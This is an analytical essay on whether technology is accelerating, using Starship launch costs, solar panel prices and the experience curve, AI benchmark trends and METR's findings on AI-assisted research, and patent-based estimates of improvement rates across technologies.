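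The number of times each Starship flies affects the price more than anything else. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* reports the company's target as $10 to $100 per kilogram, which assumes that a vehicle costing about $90 million will fly 100 times. If each flight carries 100 tonnes, construction costs $900 per kilogram for a vehicle that flies once, $90 if it flies ten times and $9 if it flies 100 times. The $10 target therefore leaves about $1 per kilogram for fuel, staff, repairs and the launch site.

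The target of $10 per kilogram leaves nothing for development either. Roulette and Wang of Reuters reported in May 2026 that SpaceX had spent more than $15 billion on Starship. Spread over a thousand full flights, that alone would add $150 per kilogram. SpaceX's share prospectus is more cautious, and describes an aim of cutting the cost by 99% or more from the historical average, to $185 per kilogram or less.

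Even $185 would be one-fifteenth of Falcon 9's best figure. But NASA made similar promises for the Shuttle. In the early 1970s it expected dozens of flights a year at around $10 million each in the dollars of the time, and the Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year. Starship has already done things the Shuttle's designers didn't attempt, so the comparison may be too harsh. For now, though, a chart of launch costs should end with Falcon 9.

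Kilograms may not be the best unit for every purpose. Each of Starship's two orbital flights carried 26 new Starlink satellites, fewer than half the 60 that SpaceX eventually expects to fit. The company estimates that 26 of them still add as much internet capacity as ten Falcon 9 launches of the older model. Most of that gain comes from better electronics, which don't provide a similar gain when the payload is people or heavy cargo. This supports the argument that a field speeds up when its output is information.

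### Solar cells, panels and power stations

Solar power also looks fast on some measures but slow on efficiency, the share of sunlight that a cell turns into electricity. Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical silicon cell in 1954, with an efficiency of about 6%. The laboratory record for silicon had reached 25% by 1999 and 27.8% by 2025.

Silicon cells can't get much more efficient. Some sunlight carries too little energy to free an electron in silicon, some carries more than the cell can use, and some of the freed electrons recombine before reaching the wires. These losses limit a plain silicon cell's efficiency to about 29.4%, only 6% better than the current record. Cells that stack a second material on top of the silicon can exceed that limit, and the best have reached nearly 35%, but they have a limit too.

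Solar panel prices have changed far more than efficiency. According to Our World in Data, a research website, panels cost $1,865 per watt of capacity in 1956, $106 in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, all in 2019 dollars. Prices fell mainly because manufacturers learned to make silicon cheaply, slice it thinly, waste less of it and run much larger factories. Efficiency accounts for very little of the drop.

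| Measure | Period | Change | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record efficiency, silicon cell | 1954–1999 | 6% to 25% | +3.2% |
| Record efficiency, silicon cell | 1999–2025 | 25% to 27.8% | +0.4% |
| Panel price per watt | 1956–1976 | $1,865 to $106 | −13% |
| Panel price per watt | 1976–2019 | $106 to $0.38 | −12% |
| World capacity | 2000–2010 | 1 to 40 gigawatts | +45% |
| World capacity | 2010–2024 | 40 to 1,860 gigawatts | +32% |
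| Share of world electricity | 2015–2024 | 1.1% to 6.9% | +23% |

The fall in solar prices is one of the best examples of exponential improvement outside computing, though critics used to call the technology slow. The exponential trend has not accelerated, however. Prices fell at nearly the same rate before and after 1976, and installed capacity has grown more slowly, in percentage terms, since 2010 than before.

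The long-run average includes a pause between about 2004 and 2008, when panel prices hardly fell because subsidies in Germany and elsewhere raised demand faster than suppliers could increase production of purified silicon. New silicon plants then opened, and panels became several times cheaper within about four years.

More recent solar prices overstate technological progress. Chinese wholesale prices fell to about 10 cents per watt by the end of 2024, but factories had far more capacity than orders, and several of the largest manufacturers were losing money. Part of that drop therefore came at shareholders' expense rather than from better technology. SpaceX's prices, by contrast, understate its progress because it has little competition.

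Panels are also only part of the price of a solar installation. An American household pays around $3 per watt for a rooftop system, and the panels account for about a tenth of that. The rest goes on labour, permits, wiring, sales and profit. If panels were free, the bill would fall by only about 10%. Amdahl's law applies here again, with construction as the slow step.

Capacity can also mislead, because solar panels produce no power at night. Over a full year, the world's panels produce about 15% of what they would if they ran constantly at full power. Solar's share of electricity avoids this problem. Ember, an energy think tank, found that solar supplied 6.9% of the world's electricity in 2024 and 8.8% in the first half of 2025. Its share of all energy, including fuel for vehicles, heating and industry, is much lower.

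### The experience curve

Solar prices fell steadily through oil shocks, subsidies, bankruptcies and a silicon shortage. The usual explanation is the experience curve, or Wright's law, which the American engineer Theodore Wright described for aeroplanes in 1936. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate. For solar panels it has been about 20%.

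With a learning rate of 20%, one doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost to 80% of its starting level, two cut it to 64%, and ten cut it to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In general, if cumulative production has grown from Q₀ to Q and the learning rate is L, the cost is c = c₀(1 − L)^d, where c₀ is the starting cost and d = log₂(Q/Q₀) is the number of doublings.

Time is not a variable in the law, so the yearly fall in cost depends on how fast cumulative production grows. If cumulative production grows by 30% a year, it goes through log₂ 1.3 = 0.38 doublings a year. The cost is then multiplied each year by 0.8^0.38, or 0.92, so it falls by about 8%. As long as cumulative production keeps growing at 30% a year, the cost falls exponentially at that rate.

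The table gives the yearly fall in cost for other combinations.

| Growth of cumulative production | Learning rate 20% | Learning rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 3% | 5% |
| 30% a year | 8% | 13% |
| 60% a year | 14% | 22% |

The price of solar panels can keep falling faster only if deployment keeps speeding up or the learning rate keeps rising. There is no obvious reason for the learning rate to keep rising, and deployment can't speed up forever because demand for panels will eventually be met. Solar's share of today's electricity supply can double only three and a half more times before it reaches 100%. At a 20% learning rate, three and a half doublings of production would cut the price of panels by a little over half.

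Electric cars, heat pumps and data centres all raise the demand for electricity, and old panels need replacing, so the curve could continue. But progress along the experience curve depends on how much people buy, so the curve doesn't support the idea that improvement speeds up by itself.

The direction of cause is also unclear. Higher production lowers prices, but lower prices also raise production because cheaper panels sell better. And when production grows at a steady rate, Wright's law gives the same price curve as a constant yearly percentage fall.

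### Forecasts that were too low and too high

Official forecasters underestimated solar power for most of two decades. In 2009 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of rich countries, projected that world solar capacity would grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. Greenpeace's much higher 2009 scenario of 921 gigawatts by 2030 was also too low, and the world reached that level about eight years early.

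*Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way et al., 2022) checked 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the large models that economists use to study climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year.

The modellers had often built in limits on how fast solar could grow or how cheap it could get. Since the experience curve links cost to deployment, each error made the other worse. When a model limited the number of panels, its projected costs fell little, and the high price then seemed to justify the limit.

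Solar costs fell faster between 2010 and 2020 than even the experience curve would have predicted. World capacity doubled about four times in that decade, so at a 20% learning rate, costs should have fallen by about 9% a year. They fell by 15% a year, which implies a learning rate of more than 30%. The end of the silicon shortage probably caused some of that fall.

Kurzweil made the opposite mistake. In 2008 he said that solar power was doubling every two years, so it would grow a thousandfold in twenty years and meet all of the world's energy needs by 2028. In 2016 he put solar at 2% of the world's energy, six doublings or twelve years away from 100%, which again gave 2028.

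His growth rate was a good guess. World solar capacity was about 15 gigawatts in 2008. The table compares the 2024 capacity implied by his forecast and the IEA's, assuming steady percentage growth.

| Source | Implied world capacity in 2024 | Compared with the actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2009 | about 120 gigawatts | 15 times too low |
| Kurzweil, 2008 | about 3,800 gigawatts | 2 times too high |
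| Actual | about 1,860 gigawatts | |

Kurzweil's forecast was much closer than the experts' forecasts, and he made it by extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart. On this evidence, his forecast would have been more useful than theirs to anyone planning a power grid in 2008.

His conclusion was still far off. Doubling every two years from 2% in 2016 would have brought solar to 32% of the world's energy in 2024. It supplied about 7% of electricity that year, and between 1% and 3% of all energy, depending on how analysts compare electricity with fuel. The growth rate explains only part of the error. His starting point was also too high, since solar provided about 1.3% of electricity and less than 1% of all energy in 2016.

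The thousandfold increase wouldn't have been enough either. A thousand times 2008's capacity is 15,000 gigawatts, which would generate around 19,000 terawatt-hours a year. That is about 60% of the electricity the world used in 2024 and a much smaller share of its total energy use.

The last doubling is the least plausible. It would have taken solar from half of the world's energy to all of it in two years, which would have required owners to replace the remaining furnaces, ships and power stations long before they wore out. An exponential that forecasts a technology's growth very well at a 1% share can be badly wrong by the time the share reaches 50%.

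Forecasters now expect solar growth to slow. In its 2025 outlook, the IEA projected that the world would add about 4,600 gigawatts of renewable capacity between 2025 and 2030, roughly four-fifths of it solar. That is about 600 gigawatts of solar a year, close to what the world installed in 2024. At that constant pace, the annual growth rate of total solar capacity would fall to about 12% by 2030.

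The IEA has predicted this kind of levelling off many times and been wrong. It has better reasons now, because solar is no longer small. China, which installs more than half of the world's panels, ended guaranteed prices for new solar projects in 2025, and the United States cut its tax credits. In sunny places, panels already produce more power at midday than the grid can use, so further growth depends on batteries. Batteries are also getting cheaper quickly, so the IEA may well be underestimating solar again.

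### If rockets had learned like solar panels

The experience curve offers one explanation for why launch costs stagnated while solar prices fell. Launch teams have made only about 7,400 attempts to reach orbit since 1957, and in 2025, the busiest year ever, they added less than 5% to the total. If each doubling of experience cut costs by 20%, growth that slow would cut them by only 1.5% a year. Solar manufacturers doubled their cumulative output every two or three years. They made millions of nearly identical panels, so they could try a change on one production line and see the result within weeks.

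Rocket builders gained little experience because governments bought few launches, paid whatever they cost and accepted designs that spread the work among many contractors. After Apollo, the United States also had no goal that required frequent flights. Physics made rockets difficult, but demand and organisation did much to keep them expensive, as they did with nuclear plants.

SpaceX is the exception. It had launched about 7,400 tonnes by March 2026, nearly a third of it in 2025. Its cumulative total grew by 48% that year, faster than solar capacity. If launches had the same learning rate as solar panels, which nobody has established, that growth would have cut its cost per kilogram by about 12%. The list price shows no fall that large, and SpaceX doesn't publish its cost.

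## Is AI still an example of slow progress?

Critics of the singularity used to list artificial intelligence alongside spaceflight as a technology whose progress had failed to speed up, but AI has since changed more than anything else on their list. It provides the best recent evidence of acceleration, although most of that evidence covers only about two years and comes from tests whose units are hard to interpret.

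### Missed dates

AI got its name from a proposal for a two-month project at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The linguist Bender (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that the four proposers planned to work on neural networks, programming languages and self-improving machines, among other things. In 1965, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century.

AI lost much of its funding twice. In the mid-1970s, the British and American governments cut funding after early promises about translation and reasoning went largely unmet. In the late 1980s, companies lost interest in expert systems, which were built from hand-written rules and were expensive to maintain.

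The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecast on hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that matching a human brain would take ten trillion calculations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 computer to reach it by 2030. Both milestones came early. China's Tianhe-1A, the fastest computer of late 2010, cost about $88 million and delivered roughly thirty times Moravec's required speed for each $10 million spent. The graphics card in the earlier table met his $1,000 forecast at least seven years early.

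In 2010, nobody could build a machine that held an open-ended conversation. Computing power had grown exponentially for decades without producing the ability people expected from it, so critics had good reason to call progress in AI slow.

Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. If so, a single curve of AI progress combines different technologies, much as Kurzweil's chart combines mechanical calculators and silicon chips. The expert systems of the 1980s were not early versions of today's language models, so their failure is weak evidence of how fast current methods can improve.

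### How the example turned

Neural networks made their breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and ChatGPT brought language models to the public ten years later. Even in 2022, forecasters with strong records expected slower progress than they got. The philosopher Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that a group of these "superforecasters" gave AI a 2.3% chance of scoring a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that it did so in July 2025.

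In 2026, AI went well beyond competition problems. AI systems found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. By September, AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million reward each. In November, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

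AI is clearly advancing now, but these results are another list of milestones, and such lists can't show whether the rate of improvement is rising.

### How long a task can AI do?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure with a real unit. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times, and fits a curve of this form:

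probability of success = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's "time horizon", and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in March 2023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached more than five hours that November. The next table gives the doubling times in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which replaced some of the tasks and added longer ones.

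| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Doubling times that shrink like this are acceleration in the strict sense. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, extended the measurements to much longer tasks. Citing that update, Williams gives a doubling time of three to four months since 2024. This is no shorter than the 89 days METR reported in January, so the pace seems to have picked up once, around 2024, and then held steady rather than continuing to accelerate, as happened with computing in the 1940s.

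The size of the break is uncertain. The doubling time since 2023 is a fifth shorter in the third column of the table than in the second, although the two columns cover mostly the same models. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and random noise. The data are weakest for the long tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 that would take a person eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

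In mid-January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the record time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had already reached about half that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also represent unequal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

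The best models were crossing that easy stretch in 2024, so part of the speed-up may come from the scale. But the scale can't explain all of it, because the horizon also grew quickly above that stretch. It went from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6 in less than a year, doubling every 97 days. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was only 5.3 hours, the doubling time was still under five months.

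### Points on an arbitrary scale

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a broader measure that combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one score. The index treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as 1/[1 + e^(−a(θ − b))], where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply scores rise with ability.

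The formula depends only on the difference between θ and b, so the data don't determine where zero is or how large a point should be. Epoch AI sets both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, which makes a point one-twentieth of the distance between them.

Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. The best models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year.

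Percentage changes in these scores are meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. A gain of 14 points is 10% of 140, but if Epoch AI had set its two reference scores at 30 and 50, the 140 would be 40 and the same gain would be 35%. The straight line is also consistent with exponential growth. In the formula, each additional point multiplies a model's odds of success by a constant factor, as does each doubling of the time horizon in METR's curve, so a straight line in points corresponds to an exponential in hours.

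A change of slope is more informative, because moving the reference scores can't bend a straight line, although stretching one part of the scale can. Ten points between two weak models may not represent the same amount of progress as ten points between two strong ones, and Fithian's result shows that this kind of unevenness does occur. An index like this can therefore support a claim of acceleration only together with measures that have their own units.

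In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The previous record was 169. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 in June, and a trend of 14 points a year from there would have reached about 168 by November, so the new score was roughly five months ahead of the trend. Scores for recent models are uncertain by about three points either way, so one result could be partly luck, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within days.

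Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability. It compared the curves by fitting each one to the earlier data and checking how well that curve predicted the next six months.

The index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score had all sped up. Two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, predicted them best. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several curves that keep getting steeper did almost as well on individual measures, so the test couldn't rule out continuing acceleration, but it gave no special support to the hyperbola.

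### What the tests leave out

The fourth measure, scores on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in pace.

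Developers improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and a program rewards the correct ones. This works best where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Benchmarks tend to cover the same subjects because the answers are easy to mark. The tests therefore overrepresent the work that AI companies are best at improving, a selection bias that can arise without anyone being dishonest.

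Anyone who builds an index also has to select benchmarks that old models partly solve and new ones don't yet fully solve, because only those can show a long trend. When every model passes a test, test-makers replace it with problems that current models fail. Scores on each new test therefore start near zero and may rise steeply, whether or not general progress has sped up.

Results are weaker on tasks that require judgement. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects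 of its employees, including the two models at the top of its index.

### Chips and budgets

AI could improve faster just because companies are spending more on it. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether the recent acceleration is a different kind of progress or the result of higher spending, and they doubt that benchmark curves can answer the question.

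AI progress can be roughly divided between software on one side and hardware and spending on the other. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, better software reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability about sixfold each year. Epoch AI has also estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. If we take 4.5 as that growth rate, the two together are equivalent to a 27-fold yearly increase in computing power. On a logarithmic scale, hardware and spending account for about 46% of that increase and software for 54%.

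If ability rises with the logarithm of this total, about 6 of the 14 points a year come from more computing power. If growth in computing power slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the index would rise by 11 or 12 points a year. With no growth, it would rise by fewer than 8. These figures are probably too high, because researchers need computing power to find better software, so a slowdown in spending would also slow software progress.

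Growth in the supply of chips has already slowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Progress on the benchmarks sped up during the same years, so faster growth in chip supply can't explain the acceleration.

The recent pace of AI progress may depend on a change in how companies use their chips. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on LessWrong, attributes it to rapid growth in the computing power used for reinforcement learning. A company that raises reinforcement learning's share of its computing power from 1% to 50% gets a fiftyfold increase, but can do so only once. The post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. No slowdown was visible by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

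Revenue, which helps pay for the chips, is growing faster each year. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined rate approaches tenfold as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company speeds up.

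Any sum of exponentials with different steady growth rates accelerates in this way. Its growth rate rises towards that of its fastest-growing part and then levels off. Tenfold annual growth can't last long in any case, since three years of it would take a company's revenue from $50 billion to $50 trillion, about two-fifths of the world's output.

### Does AI now speed up its own development?

The most direct evidence for Good's feedback loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

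METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the difference. It tentatively estimated that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

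Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The remaining estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

Epoch AI's public scores give a similar figure for the industry. The record rose by about 15 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then by about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5.2, which is roughly 1.5 times as fast. If the second period ends in June 2026, with Claude Fable 5, the ratio is only 1.2, so the estimate depends heavily on the November jump. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could suggest a single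 step up, but says that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. AI's ability depends on training compute and better methods, so if better methods alone caused the doubling, they must be arriving two to three times as fast. Finding them takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about twelve.

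Cotra writes in her subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But she infers the tenfold figure from METR's doubling by assuming that AI caused the doubling, rather than measuring it separately. Her arithmetic also implies that extra labour has a weak effect on the pace. A tenfold increase in effective labour only doubles it, and doubling it again would take another tenfold increase unless computing power grew faster as well.

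### The case against a runaway

In September 2026, five weeks before METR's assessment, the futurist Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve much faster than nearly any other technology.

In a simple model, people and chips produce one unit of progress, and each unit of progress enables AI to contribute r more. The total is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1 and grows without limit when r is 1 or more. If the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak for unlimited growth, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI adds 11% to 25% to the progress that people and chips produce alone. For AI to double that progress, r would have to be 0.5.

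If METR is right, the loop at Anthropic may be stronger than Naam thought and still fall well short of a runaway. But r can change. It must have been close to zero a few years ago, when models could hardly program. It will rise if better models take over more of the research, and fall if new ideas get harder to find faster than the models improve. The same uncertainty applies to φ in the model of computing.

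After METR's report, Naam returned to the subject in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares forecasts with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, time horizons that others had extrapolated from the Epoch index were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

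Real work is messier than METR's tasks, so it is no surprise that time horizons are shorter there, and they could still double every few months. Slower growth would matter more because it would seriously weaken the case for an imminent explosion, but four months of data from one company can't settle whether growth is slower.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) raises more general objections. He grants for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumptions about how fast it would grow after that. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to rise a thousandfold, so most defenders of an intelligence explosion assume faster growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after eighteen months.

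Thorstad thinks a claim of such unusual growth needs exceptionally strong evidence, and that its defenders have given only suggestive arguments. He adds that good ideas become harder to find in nearly every field, so the returns from machines improving themselves should fall. He also asks what it would mean for a machine's intelligence to grow by a factor of millions.

METR looked for acceleration inside an AI company and found it, which nobody had done when Thorstad wrote. This is the best answer to the demand for evidence, but it shows only a doubling of the pace over one year at one company, which is far less than a thousandfold rise.

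Cotra accepts that ideas get harder to find but still expects acceleration, because an AI company can do more research by running more copies of a model, and better models do better research. Chipmakers, by contrast, had to hire more engineers to keep up their pace. The supply of AI research could therefore grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, but that doesn't mean it will.

Thorstad's complaint about units is the hardest to answer. A time horizon that doubles every three or four months grows a thousandfold in about three years, but nobody can say how much more intelligent that makes a machine. Defenders make a stronger case when they cite what AI has done, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, than when they cite multiples of intelligence.

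Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their arguments show at most that the believers are wrong about speed and scale. The believers have a better record on the direction of change. Early predictions missed their dates because people expected too much of AI, but most of the missed forecasts in recent years underestimated it.

### The announcements of 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes Elon Musk saying much the same, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saying we are "in the foothills of the singularity".

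Whether they are right depends on the definition. Axios describes the singularity as the point when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. METR's finding comes close to meeting that definition, but so would any loop with an r above zero, including one that fades out. The stronger definition, a change so fast that human affairs can't continue as before, requires evidence from outside the laboratories. Axios notes that even a rapid intelligence explosion could take far longer to transform daily life, because companies, governments and workers would have to adapt.

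In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) reply that today's models can't make themselves smarter. A model's internal settings stay fixed after training, and people have to start a new training run to improve them. They also argue that human and machine intelligence don't lie on a single scale, so it makes no sense to ask when one will overtake the other.

Riemer and Peter's point about fixed settings is weaker than it looks. Good's argument required only that a machine design a better successor, not that it rewrite itself, and models already do part of that work. Their point about human control is stronger. People still choose the research goals, check the results and run the data centres, so AI is not improving itself independently. The executives also sell the technology they are describing, so measurements deserve more weight than their announcements.

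### One technology among many

AI is now progressing quickly, so it no longer counts as a counterexample to accelerating technological change. Anyone who still lists it with airliners and construction as a slow-moving field is using old data. AI's rise should also make critics more careful about treating a long stall as permanent.

Fast progress in AI doesn't show that technology in general is accelerating. AI is one case, and people now cite it because it is fast, just as they once cited it because it was slow. It also isn't independent of computing, the best case on Kurzweil's side, because today's models depend on decades of cheaper computing. Counting the two as separate examples of rapid progress partly counts the same thing twice, as critics do when they count nuclear plants and construction as separate examples of slow progress.

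AI could still matter more than most technologies because it can help improve others. If it made drug trials more likely to succeed or houses cheaper to build, progress in those slow fields would speed up too. That would be a new cause of acceleration, starting in the 2020s, rather than a continuation of the trend Kurzweil traced back to the origin of life.

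## What do broad samples of technologies show?

Several studies have measured many technologies at once instead of relying on well-known cases. The broadest covers nearly every American patent, and smaller ones pool cost records for dozens of products. These studies find that steady exponential improvement is common but usually much slower than Moore's law. They provide weaker evidence on whether the rates of improvement are rising.

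### Five million patents

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) sorted 5.1 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 "domains", or groups of inventions that do the same job using the same body of knowledge.

Patent offices file each patent under two systems, one American and one international, and the study looked for overlaps between their classes. For example, 62,113 patents were in the American class for internal-combustion engines and 35,318 were in a similar international class. The 20,575 patents in both became one domain. The researchers discarded overlaps smaller than chance would produce, put each patent in only one domain, and kept the domains with at least 100 patents. These domains contain 97% of all the patents.

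Patents don't record how well a product performs, so the study inferred improvement rates from citations. A patent is "central" if it often lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. The study measured centrality by comparing the real citation network with 1,000 shuffled versions in which each patent kept its number of citations. It then used a formula to convert the average centrality of a domain's patents into a yearly improvement rate. The reasoning is that technologies with central patents probably benefit more from advances in other fields.

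The estimated improvement rates range from 1.9% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8%, for network management. The average is 19%, but a few very fast domains raise it. More than 60% of domains improve by less than 12.5% a year, and 83% by less than 25%. Only 201 domains, or 11%, improve faster than the study's estimate of 36.5% for computer chips. The twenty fastest all involve software, while the twenty slowest include candles, tool handles and hammocks.

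These shares count every domain equally, so hammocks carry as much weight as semiconductors. Among the fifty largest domains, which hold 39% of the patents, only 12 improve by less than 12.5% a year, and 19 improve faster than computer chips. Inventors therefore do much of their work in fast-improving domains, even though most domains improve slowly.

*Research Policy* published a revised version in 2021 as *Technological Improvement Rate Predictions for All Technologies*. Its rates run from 2% to 216%, and a different software domain ranks first, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*. The average is still 19%, with robotics just below it at 18.5%, according to figures quoted in Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021). The typical rate therefore seems more reliable than the extremes.

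### What the percentages mean

The study describes its rates as percentage changes per year, but k in its performance equation, Q = Q₀e^(kt), is a continuous rate. A continuous rate of 100% multiplies performance by 2.72 in a year, whereas ordinary yearly growth of 100% doubles it. The table gives the doubling time under each reading.

| Domain or statistic | Rate | Doubling time, continuous | Doubling time, compounded yearly |
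|---|---|---|---|
| Hair removal and wrinkle treatment | 1.9% | 36 years | 37 years |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 9.8 years | 10.1 years |
| Upper limit for more than 60% of domains | 12.5% | 5.5 years | 5.9 years |
| Average domain | 19.2% | 3.6 years | 3.9 years |
| Computer chips | 36.5% | 1.9 years | 2.2 years |
| Network management | 228.8% | 3.6 months | 7 months |

The distinction between continuous and yearly compounded rates hardly matters for technologies that improve slowly. It may explain why MIT News gives the rate for chips as 36.5% in a caption and 42% in the text, since a continuous rate of 36.5% equals 44% compounded yearly.

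For network management, performance would improve about nine-billion-fold over ten years on the continuous reading and 150,000-fold on the other. It is hard to say what could have improved nine-billion-fold, and nobody has measured such an improvement.

### Thirty measured technologies

The formula that estimates a technology's rate of improvement from its centrality is based on only 30 technologies with measured histories. Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, began collecting such histories in 2003. He told MIT News that "a lot of things" weren't improving as fast as Moore's law, and he wanted to measure them. For each technology, he chose suitable measures of performance and calculated its rate of improvement from the data.

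This sample is better than a list of famous successes, but it isn't random, because it includes only technologies whose performance someone had recorded over a long period. The 30 technologies account for less than 15% of American patents, and Singh and colleagues note that researchers have rarely, if ever, made such measurements for software or clinical medicine. The highest estimates are for software, so there are almost no measurements to check them against.

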